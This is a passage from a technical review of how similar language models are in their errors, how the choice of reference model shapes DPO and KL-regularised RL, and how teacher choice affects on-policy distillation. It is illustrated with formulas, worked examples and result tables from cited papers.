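However, the measure ignores how often two models both fail on the same question. Two models could make identical mistakes on the few questions they both get wrong and still catch most of each other's errors, so both the measure and the rate of shared failure matter when choosing a judge.

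### Measurements on newer models

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, combined the two numbers and replaced the assumption of evenly spread errors. They had 38 models, including GPT-5.6, answer questions from ten benchmarks five times each. For each pair, they computed how often both models gave the same wrong answer in cases where at least one was wrong. They estimated chance agreement from the wrong answers of the other 36 models, so a wrong answer that is common across models no longer counts as evidence that two particular models are alike. Agreement was still above chance, with average corrected scores of about 0.14 out of a maximum of 1.

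Newer models also tend to share errors with others of similar ability, even across companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared judges on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two responses. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for frontier judges from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini judges. Between frontier and open-weight judges, it was only 0.07. This suggests that choosing a judge from another company doesn't ensure independent errors. Some of the correlation could come from wrong labels, though, because accurate judges would all appear to fail on the same mislabelled pairs.

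*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on numerical estimates. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65 after adjustments for extreme values. An audit found possible label errors in 5.5% of the questions, but removing them changed the average error per question by only 5.3%, so label errors were not the main cause of the shared error. Unlike on the leaderboards, models from the same family weren't distinguishably more alike than others.

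Shared mistakes limit the value of asking several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) seems to contradict the trend, but its measure of similarity doesn't adjust for accuracy. Among 12 models tested on common-sense traps, the weaker open-weight models were most alike and Claude Opus 4.7 was the most unusual. The paper's matrix gives the share of questions that both models in a pair failed, so weak models would have high values even if their mistakes were unconnected.

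### Comparing free text

Since CAPA can't compare open-ended responses, researchers have to use other measures of similarity. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) found that models' responses to two sets of creative prompts had become more alike since 2023. These prompts have no correct answers, so the finding doesn't show that the models' mistakes have also become more alike.

Tieman and Markou tested whether free text can predict shared mistakes. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much two responses have in common by compressing them together. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x, the distance is

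$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}.$$

Two responses that compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 together have a distance of 0.6. The researchers shuffled the bytes of each response, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that they could predict from the shuffled text. The remainder reflects the order of the bytes rather than how often each one occurs.

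Pairs with a larger remaining distance shared fewer mistakes on all ten benchmarks, after adjustments for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.22, and the corrected score for shared mistakes fell from 0.167 among the closest pairs to 0.086 among the most distant. Similarity of meaning alone predicted almost none of the variation in shared mistakes. The compression measure requires no answer key or access to probabilities, but its correlation with shared mistakes is weak and depends on the shuffling step. Without that step, more distant pairs shared slightly more mistakes.

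## Experiments that replace the reference model

Testing whether any of these measures predicts compatibility requires experiments that swap one model for another. The reference model is a good one to swap first because it appears in only one place in the training formula, so one can work out in advance what replacing it will change.

### How the reference enters the formula

Training with a reference penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

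$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x. This problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

in which Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference gives response A a probability of 0.8 and response B 0.2, and only B earns a reward, of 1. With β = 1, the best policy gives B a probability of 0.40, and with β = 0.1 more than 0.999. But if the reference gave B only one chance in a million, the best policy at β = 0.1 would give it just 0.02. A reference can therefore hold the policy back from good responses that it would hardly ever write itself.

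DPO solves the same solution for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Under DPO's preference model, people prefer y_w to y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). The Z(x) term cancels in this difference, so the policy can train directly on preference pairs, with β log(π_θ/π_ref) as an implicit reward.

The resulting loss is easier to read in terms of margins. A model's margin on a pair is the log probability it gives the better response minus the log probability it gives the worse one. If Δ_θ is the policy's margin and Δ_ref the reference's, the loss for one pair is

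$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big), \qquad\text{with gradient}\qquad -\beta\, \lambda\, \nabla_\theta \Delta_\theta, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_{\text{ref}} - \Delta_\theta)\big).$$

The weight λ sets how much the policy learns from the pair. With a copy of the policy as reference, the two margins start out equal, the implicit reward is zero for every response, and every pair has a weight of 0.5. An outside reference has margins of its own, so the weights differ before the policy has learned anything. These are the starting weights when the margins differ by 30 nats:

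| β | Reference's margin is higher | Reference's margin is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | almost 1 | about 10⁻¹³ |

At β = 0.1, the policy learns almost twice as much as usual from the first kind of pair and a tenth of the usual amount from the second. A disagreement of only 0.1 nats per token adds up to thirty nats over one 300-token response. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes the reference as a data weight adjuster.

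At β = 1, the weight stays near 1 until the policy's margin reaches the reference's, then falls to almost zero. The reference therefore sets a target margin for each pair, which is a bigger role than limiting how much the policy changes. In either role, it affects training only through its margins, so two references with the same margin on every training pair would produce the same policy, even if they write very different text.

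In reinforcement learning, where the KL penalty is a separate term, a reference copied from the initial policy has no effect at first because the KL is zero. An outside reference pulls the policy towards itself from the first step, as an on-policy teacher would, and the reward must outweigh that pull wherever the two conflict.

### Two policies and two outside references

Liu and colleagues trained two policies with 7 billion parameters each. One, mistral-7b, was a Mistral base model after instruction training, and the other, tulu-2-7b, came from Llama 2. Each had three possible references: itself, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The preference pairs were the same throughout. The score is the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's responses with GPT-4's own. These are the best scores over all values of β, with the best β in brackets:

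| Policy | Before training | Itself as reference | Mistral-Instruct | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-7b | 7.57 | 16.25 (0.01) | 20.25 (1) | 15.37 (0.01) |
| tulu-2-7b | 8.50 | 10.46 (0.02) | 7.85 (1) | 11.17 (1) |

The outside references, Mistral-Instruct (20.55) and Llama 3 (34.40), both scored far higher than either policy. Yet Llama 3 helped mistral-7b less as a reference than a copy of mistral-7b itself did, and training with Mistral-Instruct as the reference left tulu-2-7b worse than before.

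The full results show how much depends on β:

| β | mistral-7b with Mistral-Instruct | mistral-7b with Llama 3 | tulu-2-7b with Mistral-Instruct | tulu-2-7b with Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.74 | 13.29 | 7.61 | 9.79 |
| 1 | 20.25 | 9.59 | 7.85 | 11.17 |
| 0.1 | 19.58 | 10.99 | degenerated | 10.31 |
| 0.01 | 17.18 | 15.37 | degenerated | 9.16 |
| 0.005 | 15.34 | 11.70 | degenerated | 3.29 |

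The best β was 50 to 100 times as large with a helpful outside reference as with a copy of the untrained policy. This makes sense if the policy should move toward the outside reference but away from its own copy, which calls for a weaker penalty. The penalty can still be too weak, since tulu-2-7b also degenerated with itself as reference at β = 0.005. The collapse with Mistral-Instruct at 0.01 is harder to explain. A mismatch of 30 nats hardly changes the weights at that β, so the actual mismatches may have been much larger, but Liu and colleagues don't report them.

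Another experiment used a reference that differed from mistral-7b only in having already gone through DPO. This reference scored 16.24, and the policy trained with it reached 16.75, again with a best β of 1. When the reference was a copy of the policy but its response probabilities were computed without the prompt, the trained policy scored 13.63. Training without a reference gave a score of 12.84 and responses twice as long as with ordinary DPO.

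### Does similarity explain the results?

Liu and colleagues attribute these results to similarity within a model family, but they didn't measure that similarity. They tested only four combinations on one benchmark, so other explanations are possible.

Some of the differences are also too small to interpret. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.9 points for scores on the same benchmark. Using Llama 3 as the reference instead of the policy's own copy raised tulu-2-7b's score by 0.71 points and lowered mistral-7b's by 0.88. Each figure is also the best of five runs, chosen on the benchmark itself. Mistral-Instruct had much larger effects, raising mistral-7b's score by 4.0 points and lowering tulu-2-7b's by 2.6, with three collapsed runs. The experiment shows with some confidence that one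 reference can help one policy and harm another.

The scores at other values of β slightly strengthen the Llama 3 result. With Llama 3 as the reference, increasing β from 0.01 to 1 lowered mistral-7b's score by almost 6 points but raised tulu-2-7b's by 2. A stronger pull towards Llama 3 thus seems to have helped only tulu-2-7b, although mistral-7b regained some of the lost points at β = 10.

"The same family" also means different things in the two cases. Mistral-7b and Mistral-Instruct have the same size and, according to Liu and colleagues, the same base model. Tulu-2-7b and Llama 3 70B share a developer and a product line, but Llama 3 70B is ten times as large and uses a different tokenizer. It isn't obvious that Llama 3 70B is more similar to a Llama 2 model than Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model is. Comparing the models' log-likelihood vectors would now provide a rough check with little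 compute.

Size is another possible explanation. At β = 1, mistral-7b scored within about half a point of its reference, both with Mistral-Instruct (20.25 against 20.55) and with the DPO-trained copy (16.75 against 16.24). If a strong penalty mainly brings the policy up to the reference's level, the policy has to be able to match the reference, and a model with 7 billion parameters may be unable to match one with 70 billion. Testing tulu-2-7b with a third reference, derived from Llama 2 and about as strong as Mistral-Instruct, would have helped separate the effects of ancestry from those of size.

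### References made from the policy itself

Pan and colleagues avoided the question of family by making the reference out of the policy. They trained a copy on the preference data, went back to the untrained policy, and trained it again on the same data with the finished copy as its reference. They made some copies with DPO and others with SimPO, a related method that needs no reference and scores each response by its average log probability per token. The figures are again length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

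| Policy | Itself as reference | DPO copy as reference | SimPO copy's own score | SimPO copy as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

(The DPO copy's own score is the one in the "itself as reference" column, because that run produced the copy.)

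The policy outscored its reference in all eight cases. Extra training alone doesn't explain this. When Pan and colleagues gave ordinary DPO a second pass over the data, which takes as much compute as making a copy, the two Llama policies reached only 11.0 and 35.2. For three of the four policies, the stronger copy was also the better reference. The exception was Qwen2.5 7B instruct, whose two copies differed by only half a point. So when ancestry and size are constant, a reference's own score, unlike a teacher's accuracy, seems to be a fair guide to its usefulness.

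The best β was usually larger than with the untrained reference, as Liu and colleagues had found. For the Qwen base model, it rose from 0.005 to 0.2.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether it matters which data the copy is trained on. They split the preference pairs into halves and trained a copy of Qwen2.5 3B on each. On the first half, the policy scored 13.9 with the copy trained on that half and 12.9 with the other copy. On the second half, the scores were 14.1 and 13.8. The policy scored higher both times with the copy trained on the same half, but the differences are about the size of the noise in Gorbatovski and colleagues' scores.

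### Pairs that the reference ranks wrongly

Even a good reference model gives the worse response a higher probability than the better one in many preference pairs. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) computed margins on a full preference dataset for three references derived from Llama 3 8B. The strongest, already trained with SimPO, still had a negative margin on about 45% of pairs. Length is probably part of the reason, since every extra token lowers a response's total probability.

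On such pairs the policy can stop learning too early. Suppose β is 1, the reference's margin is −3 and the policy's is −1. The policy still gives the worse response the higher probability, but its margin is already higher than the reference's, so the pair's weight is only 0.12. Liu and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale. After they trained mistral-7b at β = 0.1, its implicit reward ranked 72% of validation pairs correctly, but its own probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly.

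Yuan and colleagues changed one term in the loss, replacing every negative reference margin with zero. In the example, this raises the weight to 0.73. With everything else the same, a Llama 3 8B policy improved from 24.3 to 28.8 on AlpacaEval 2. Their full method also used a related model trained with SimPO as the reference, and going back to the usual copy lowered scores by 4.1 points on average. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that if the label is wrong and the reference is right, the change makes the policy learn the mistake more thoroughly.

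### References that move during training

A reference can also follow the policy. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. The soft update blends the two models' parameters after every step,

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\, \theta + (1 - \alpha)\, \theta_{\text{ref}},$$

and the hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. Both restore the training signal. If the policy's margin is 60 nats ahead of the reference's at β = 0.05, the pair's weight has dropped to 0.05, and copying the policy returns it to 0.5.

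With a Llama 3 8B base model, ordinary DPO scored 18.2 on AlpacaEval 2, the soft update 27.3 and the hard update 27.7. The instruction-tuned version gained less, rising from 40.3 to 43.5 with the soft update and 42.8 with the hard update. In their own comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that the method improved all four of their policies, by 1.4 to 7.5 points. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) mentions another method, M-DPO, which also worked better with a moving reference than with a fixed one.

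The best speed for updating the reference varies a lot. The Llama 3 runs used α = 0.8, which makes the reference almost identical to the current policy. When Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same value to train a Pythia model to write summaries, the model's summaries lost to those from ordinary DPO in 75% of comparisons and won in 19%. At α = 0.6, they won slightly more often than they lost.

Pan and colleagues argue that their method, which uses a trained copy as the reference, helps because it gives the pairs unequal weights from the start. Moving references are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because a reference that follows the policy closely keeps all the weights near 0.5 and also helps. Both methods avoid tying the policy to its untrained version.

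### Resetting or dropping the penalty in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, researchers usually choose between keeping the original reference model, resetting it to the current policy, and using no reference model. The first round of training moves the model towards a policy proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). If a reset makes that policy the new reference, the next round moves the model towards one proportional to π_ref exp(2r/β), which is also the optimum for the original reference with half the β.

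*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that dividing β by the round number worked better than keeping it constant, and that resetting the reference model worked better still, although resetting and lowering β should in theory be interchangeable. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy close to responses on which the reward model has proved accurate, whereas a weak penalty lets the policy move anywhere.

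*Scaling Up RL* (2025) resets the reference for a different reason. In long training runs, the KL term grew until it dominated the loss and the policy almost stopped changing. To fix this, the paper replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy from time to time and restarted the optimizer. It acknowledges that others had argued for dropping the penalty, on the grounds that models naturally move far from their starting point when they learn to reason at length.

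Practice remains divided on the penalty. Several of the recent recipes on Lambert's list omit it, but *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, warns that in some runs the reward rises steadily while scores on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends a β of at least 0.001 and, in most cases, a fixed reference, because each reset of the reference weakens the link to the original model's abilities. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a standard reinforcement learning method collapsed without the penalty when rewards were rare. That penalty compared the policy with the snapshot that generated the current batch of responses, so it limited the size of each update more than the policy's total change over training.

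All these references are earlier versions of the policy, so the results provide little evidence about outside models. They do show that being close to the policy isn't enough to make a model a good reference. An old copy can start to hold the policy back, much as an earlier checkpoint used as an on-policy teacher can return a student to its former level.

### Several references at once

If nobody knows which reference is best, one could use several and give each a share of the penalty. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, prove that this is the same as having a single reference,

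$$\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{F(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref},1}(y \mid x)^{\alpha_1} \cdots \pi_{\text{ref},K}(y \mid x)^{\alpha_K},$$

where the weights α₁ to α_K add up to 1 and F(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a weighted geometric mean, so a response needs support from every reference. If one gives it a probability of 0.5 and the other one in a million, the equal-weight mean is 0.0007 before normalisation. One badly matched reference can thus veto responses that all the others consider likely. A penalty based on forward KL leads to the ordinary average, in which any single reference can keep a response alive.

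Disagreement between the references also limits how low the average KL can go. For two references that give a pair of responses probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), F is 0.6, and no policy can get the average KL below −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51 nats.

Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with mixtures of seven references from five families, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used older mixing formulas rather than the exact solution. They measured how often the trained policy gave the better of two responses a higher probability per token. On a safety dataset, six of the seven references, each used alone, beat every mixture. On a general dataset, one mixing method came out slightly ahead, by a margin of doubtful significance.

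Among the single references, family made little difference. Only Phi-3-Medium, the largest, was clearly worse. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference mainly checks grammatical coherence and that almost any model will do. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, but Wu and Echarghaoui's settings may explain the difference. Their loss divided every log probability by the length of the response, and β was 0.1. A mismatch of 30 nats over 300 tokens then counts as only 0.1 nats per token, which moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.5025. Yuan and colleagues searched β values of 2 and 10 for losses that divide by length. At 0.1, a reference could make a noticeable difference only if its margins were extreme. Consistent with this, Phi-3-Medium was the most overconfident reference and the most often wrong.

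This experiment is still useful because it compares measurements of the references with the results of training. The seven references' accuracy on held-out pairs had almost no relation to how the resulting policies ranked, with rank correlations of 0.02 on the safety data and 0.17 on the general data. A reference's average absolute margin was more predictive, with correlations of −0.46 and −0.30, so more confident references tended to produce worse policies. Wu and Echarghaoui attribute this largely to Phi-3, and the policy was small and trained on only 5,000 pairs. But computing the margins takes only one pass over the preference data, and they are the only information about a reference that the DPO loss uses.

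## Experiments that replace the teacher in on-policy distillation

Swapping the reference changes one part of the training signal. In on-policy distillation, swapping the teacher changes all of it.

### One training step

Each step starts with the student writing responses to a batch of prompts. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, it wrote four per prompt, each up to 7,168 tokens long. The teacher then scores every token. The resulting training signal, the teacher's log probability minus the student's, is called the token's advantage, A_t. If y_t is the token, s_t the prompt plus the response before it, and π_θ the student, the update moves the student's parameters in the direction of

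$$\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t),$$

which pushes up the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and pushes down the rest. The student then writes new responses and the cycle repeats.

Most of Li and colleagues' runs compared the two models on the student's 16 most probable tokens at each position, rather than only on the sampled token. They rescaled both models' probabilities on these tokens to add up to 1 and computed the reverse KL. Using only the sampled token worked about as well. The only clearly worse choice was the student's single most probable token, probably because a small change in the policy can change which token that is.

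They followed three measures during training, all computed on the student's own responses. The first is the overlap ratio. The second, the overlap-token advantage, looks only at the tokens that are in both models' top k. With p̄ and q̄ as the student's and teacher's probabilities rescaled to this shared set S, it is

$$\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{v \in S} \bar p(v) \log \frac{\bar q(v)}{\bar p(v)},$$

averaged over positions. The sum is minus the reverse KL on the shared tokens, so the measure is never positive and zero means perfect agreement. The third is the entropy gap, the absolute difference between the two models' next-token entropies.

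Here is one position with four possible tokens:

| Next token | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| so | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| then | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| but | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| now | 0.03 | 0.07 |

With k = 3, the models share "so" and "then", so the overlap ratio is 2/3. The student's rescaled probabilities are 0.67 and 0.33, and the teacher's are the reverse, which gives an overlap-token advantage of −0.12. The entropy gap is zero, although the models favour different tokens.

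### Two teachers with similar scores

Li and colleagues first compared two teachers of 4 billion parameters for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One was Qwen3-4B, Qwen's finished model, with its long reasoning mode switched off, and the other was Qwen3-4B-Base after they trained it with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The two teachers had broadly similar scores on three sets of competition mathematics, but the GRPO teacher produced the better student. It also had a higher overlap ratio with the student at the start. The two ratios later converged, but the difference in accuracy remained, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that an early mismatch does lasting damage.

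However, some of the GRPO teacher's advantage may come from familiar prompts rather than a closer match with the student. The researchers distilled on DAPO-Math-17K, the same problems the teacher had been trained on. In a later experiment, they got better results when they distilled on a teacher's own training problems than when they used other mathematics problems.

### Stronger teachers with nothing to add

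The next comparisons test two teachers for each student, a larger model from the student's own training pipeline and a version of that larger model with further reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, learned from either R1-Distill-7B or its further-trained version, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B. Qwen3-1.7B learned from either Qwen3-4B or a version of it with extra training in mathematics. In both families, the same-pipeline teacher helped little, while the further-trained one helped a lot. Students of the further-trained teachers also closed a larger share of the gap to their teacher's score, so the teachers' higher scores don't fully explain the difference.

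In *Prefix-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) later used several of the same pairs and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 29.9 before distillation.

| Teacher | How it was made | Student afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | same pipeline as the student | 30.7 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | R1-Distill-7B plus reinforcement learning | 35.8 |
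| JustRL-1.5B | the student plus reinforcement learning | 42.0 |

The last row is notable because JustRL-1.5B is no bigger than the student and scores slightly lower than R1-Distill-7B. In Li and colleagues' own run, the student taught by JustRL-1.5B closed more than 80% of the score gap between itself and its teacher.

They then reversed the direction and made JustRL-1.5B the student. With R1-Distill-1.5B as the teacher, it fell back almost exactly to the level it had before reinforcement learning, as one would expect from imitating a weaker model. But R1-Distill-7B, which was slightly better than JustRL-1.5B, lowered it to the same level along a nearly identical curve. The student that R1-Distill-7B taught in the earlier run had also stayed at the level of R1-Distill-1.5B.

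Li and colleagues infer that the two teachers give nearly the same probabilities to the student's text, despite their different sizes. Comparing those probabilities directly would be a stronger test, since different probabilities can lead to the same score.

These experiments are the basis for their two conditions, similar reasoning patterns and new knowledge. Every successful teacher in these experiments had gone through reinforcement learning, but results in *One Student, Many Teachers* suggest that this does not matter more than new knowledge. On science questions, a teacher fine-tuned on example answers raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 29.3% to 52.0%, while a teacher trained with reinforcement learning raised it only to 31.3%.

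"New knowledge" is still a vague term. The obvious reading is that the better teacher can solve more of the training problems. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, tested this by training on 7,000 problems that both teachers had solved and, separately, on 7,000 that both had failed:

| Student and its score before | Teacher | After problems both teachers solved | After problems both failed |
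|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, 25.5 | JustRL-1.5B | 29.9 | 31.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, 25.5 | R1-Distill-7B | 24.9 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 13.0 | Qwen3-4B with extra training | 26.4 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 13.0 | Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 14.2 |

Distillation from the good teachers worked even on problems those teachers had got wrong, so the student isn't mainly learning the answers. However, each teacher had only one attempt per problem and could probably have solved some of the failed ones on another try.

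Yang and colleagues propose that the student learns at which positions in a response to keep several next tokens likely. They measure the student's and the teacher's entropy at every position and correlate the two sequences, calling the result Entropy Shape Correlation. To test for a causal effect, they gave one teacher another's entropy pattern without changing which tokens the first teacher preferred. Using the pattern of a successful teacher was enough to improve the student.

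### Learning from shared tokens

When R1-Distill-1.5B learned from JustRL-1.5B, the overlap ratio rose, the overlap-token advantage approached zero and the entropy gap narrowed. All three stagnated when R1-Distill-7B was the teacher. Li and colleagues found the same contrast with R1-Distill-7B as the student. It improved with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B as its teacher, but barely improved with the 14-billion-parameter model from its own pipeline.

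The JustRL run was repeated with three versions of the loss to find out which tokens matter. The first covered the student's top 16 tokens, the second only those also in the teacher's top 16, and the third only tokens in one model's top 16 but not the other's. The second version did almost as well as the first, and both raised the overlap ratio from about 72% to more than 91%. The third was consistently weaker, and its overlap ratio fell before partly recovering.

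This result is not very surprising, because the shared tokens already held 97% to 99% of both models' probability. The reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so dropping the other tokens removes very little of the loss. The experiment still shows that most of the learning consists of shifting probability between tokens that were already probable under both models.

An average over all positions also hides how unevenly the models disagree. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation: Where Does the Teacher's Advantage Live?*, which shares its main title with a different paper cited earlier, scored 5.24 million positions. The student and teacher preferred different tokens at 14% of them, and the 20% of positions with the highest reverse KL accounted for 94% of the total reverse KL. At about 63% of the disagreements the paper profiled, the teacher's top token was the student's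 second or third choice.

### Whether the teacher prefers correct responses

A teacher might fail because its probabilities are unrelated to correctness. To check this, Li and colleagues averaged the advantage over each of the student's responses and compared correct responses with wrong ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response has a higher average than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC was 0.73 for JustRL-1.5B, the successful teacher, and 0.75 for R1-Distill-7B, the failing one. The failing teacher's average advantage therefore separated correct from wrong responses at least as well as the successful teacher's, so this test would not have predicted its failure.

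Li and colleagues suggest that R1-Distill-7B's advantages at different positions push the parameters in conflicting directions and partly cancel. This would explain why its gradients stayed smaller than JustRL-1.5B's late in training, even though its overlap-token advantage was larger in size. They didn't test the explanation. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. When an update included a single position, the sampled token's probability nearly always moved in the direction of its advantage, but in ordinary batches it did so only about half the time. However, this happened with several pairs of models, so interference between positions doesn't by itself separate good teachers from bad ones.

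*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, the paper in which the highest-scoring teacher was the least effective, reached a different conclusion with a similar measure. Its Informativeness is

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\big[\bar A \mid \text{correct}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\bar A \mid \text{wrong}\big],$$

where Ā is a response's average advantage per token. If the average is −0.10 for correct responses and −0.25 for wrong ones, Informativeness is 0.15. A negative value means that the teacher's signal favours wrong responses.

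The student was again Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Informativeness stayed close to zero for two ordinary Qwen3 teachers, whose students improved quickly on easy problems but soon levelled off on hard ones. It stayed negative for Qwen3-4B-GRPO, the strongest of the four teachers. For Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO it started negative and rose above zero, and its student performed best.

The strongest teacher failed less badly than the paper suggests. According to the text, this teacher's student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025 throughout training, which is hard to reconcile with the 9.4% to 13.5% in the results table. Across seven benchmarks, ordinary distillation from this teacher raised the student's score from 4.5 to 26.7, compared with 28.1 for the most effective teacher.

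The order reversed when the student was Qwen3-1.7B, which had already been post-trained. The student averaged 34.4 on four hard benchmarks with the 4-billion-parameter GRPO teacher and 33.4 with the smaller one. The difference is small, but the student trained with the smaller teacher had already matched that teacher's average, while the one trained with the larger teacher was still almost 20 points behind its teacher.

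Both papers found that a teacher's benchmark score is a poor predictor of successful distillation, and both attribute this to a mismatch with the student. They disagree over whether a teacher's preference for correct responses predicts success. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because both of Li and colleagues' teachers preferred correct responses and Qwen3-4B-GRPO did not. A preference for wrong responses could be harmful even if a preference for correct ones isn't enough for distillation to succeed. No experiment has computed both measures for the same set of teachers.

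Close agreement between the models isn't a sign of good supervision either. *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) counted the tokens on which student and teacher nearly agreed in wrong responses. These made up 69% to 75% of all response tokens, depending on the threshold. Even on problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts, such tokens made up most of every recorded wrong response. A teacher that can solve a problem may still predict the student's wrong solution quite well once that solution has begun.

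### Tokens that the student hardly ever writes

Zhang and colleagues explain why a large mismatch blocks learning. In the simplest case there is a single next-token distribution with freely adjustable scores. If the student samples a token with probability p and advantage A, one small update changes that probability by about

$$\Delta p \approx \eta\, A\, p \left[(1-p)^2 + S\right],$$

where η is the learning rate and S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all other tokens. With only two tokens, the factor after A is 0.25 for p = 0.5 but 0.002 for p = 0.001. The student would also sample the second token only once in a thousand tries. If it hardly ever writes the teacher's favourite token, it will therefore hardly ever learn to.

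This suggests measuring coverage instead, which is the probability the student gives to the teacher's preferred tokens. Zhang and colleagues measure it on the smallest set of tokens that together hold 90% of the teacher's probability. Using the teacher's top 16 tokens can be misleading. For example, the teacher might give one token a probability of 0.95, while the student gives it 0.01 and puts 0.9 on the teacher's tenth-ranked token. Coverage would then be at least 0.91 on the top 16, but only 0.01 on the 90% set, which contains just the first token.

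Forward KL was measured on fixed text from the teacher before and after training, to separate learning from changes in what the student writes. The KL rose mainly where coverage was low, almost regardless of the student's probability on the top 16 tokens. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the student R1-Distill-1.5B had high coverage and learned well. Another student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, had much lower coverage and drifted further from the teacher at some of the worst-matched positions.

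One badly matched token can also disturb the rest of the batch, because all positions share the same parameters. In a sample of 200 positions from this second pair, the end-of-text token had an advantage of −22.5, which means the teacher assigned it a probability about six billion times lower than the student did. It accounted for 32% of all influence between positions. Training on such a mismatch makes the student less likely to end a text in its own way, but doesn't teach it to end one as the teacher does.

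The student can end up repeating itself at great length while the tokens the models share still hold most of the probability. Zhang and colleagues call this spurious agreement. As with the student trained by SimCT, the models agree because repetitive text is easy to predict.

### Measures before and during training

A measure can help choose a teacher only if it works before training, but most of this evidence comes from curves recorded during training. The initial overlap ratio did not consistently identify the better teacher. The better teacher started with the higher overlap in the comparison of the two 4-billion-parameter teachers, but with the lower overlap in the comparison of JustRL-1.5B with R1-Distill-7B.

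*One Student, Many Teachers* offers a way to reconcile these results. On science and tool-use tasks, its best teachers began with moderate overlap with the student. Copies of the student that had seen the correct answer began at 85% or more and taught the student almost nothing, while the larger Qwen models began at about 55% to 65% and mostly gave small gains. The moderate range was inferred from the same runs that are used as evidence for it, so it still needs to be tested on new teachers.

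The paper found that growth in overlap during training was a much better predictor than initial overlap, but it plotted this for only two of its four tasks. Calculated from its results for nine single-task teachers, the rank correlation between growth in overlap and the student's final accuracy is 0.80 for science and 0.65 for tool use, but only about 0.35 for mathematics and biology. In mathematics, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the student's accuracy rose from 16.4% to 85.2% while overlap grew by only 1.3 percentage points. In biology, overlap with one fine-tuned teacher grew by 30.1 points and the student's accuracy fell slightly, although that test has only 50 questions.

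| Measure | Before training | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap ratio | conflicting results, perhaps best when moderate | usually rises in successful runs |
| Informativeness | negative for the teacher that turned out best | rose above zero for the best teacher, stayed negative for the worst |
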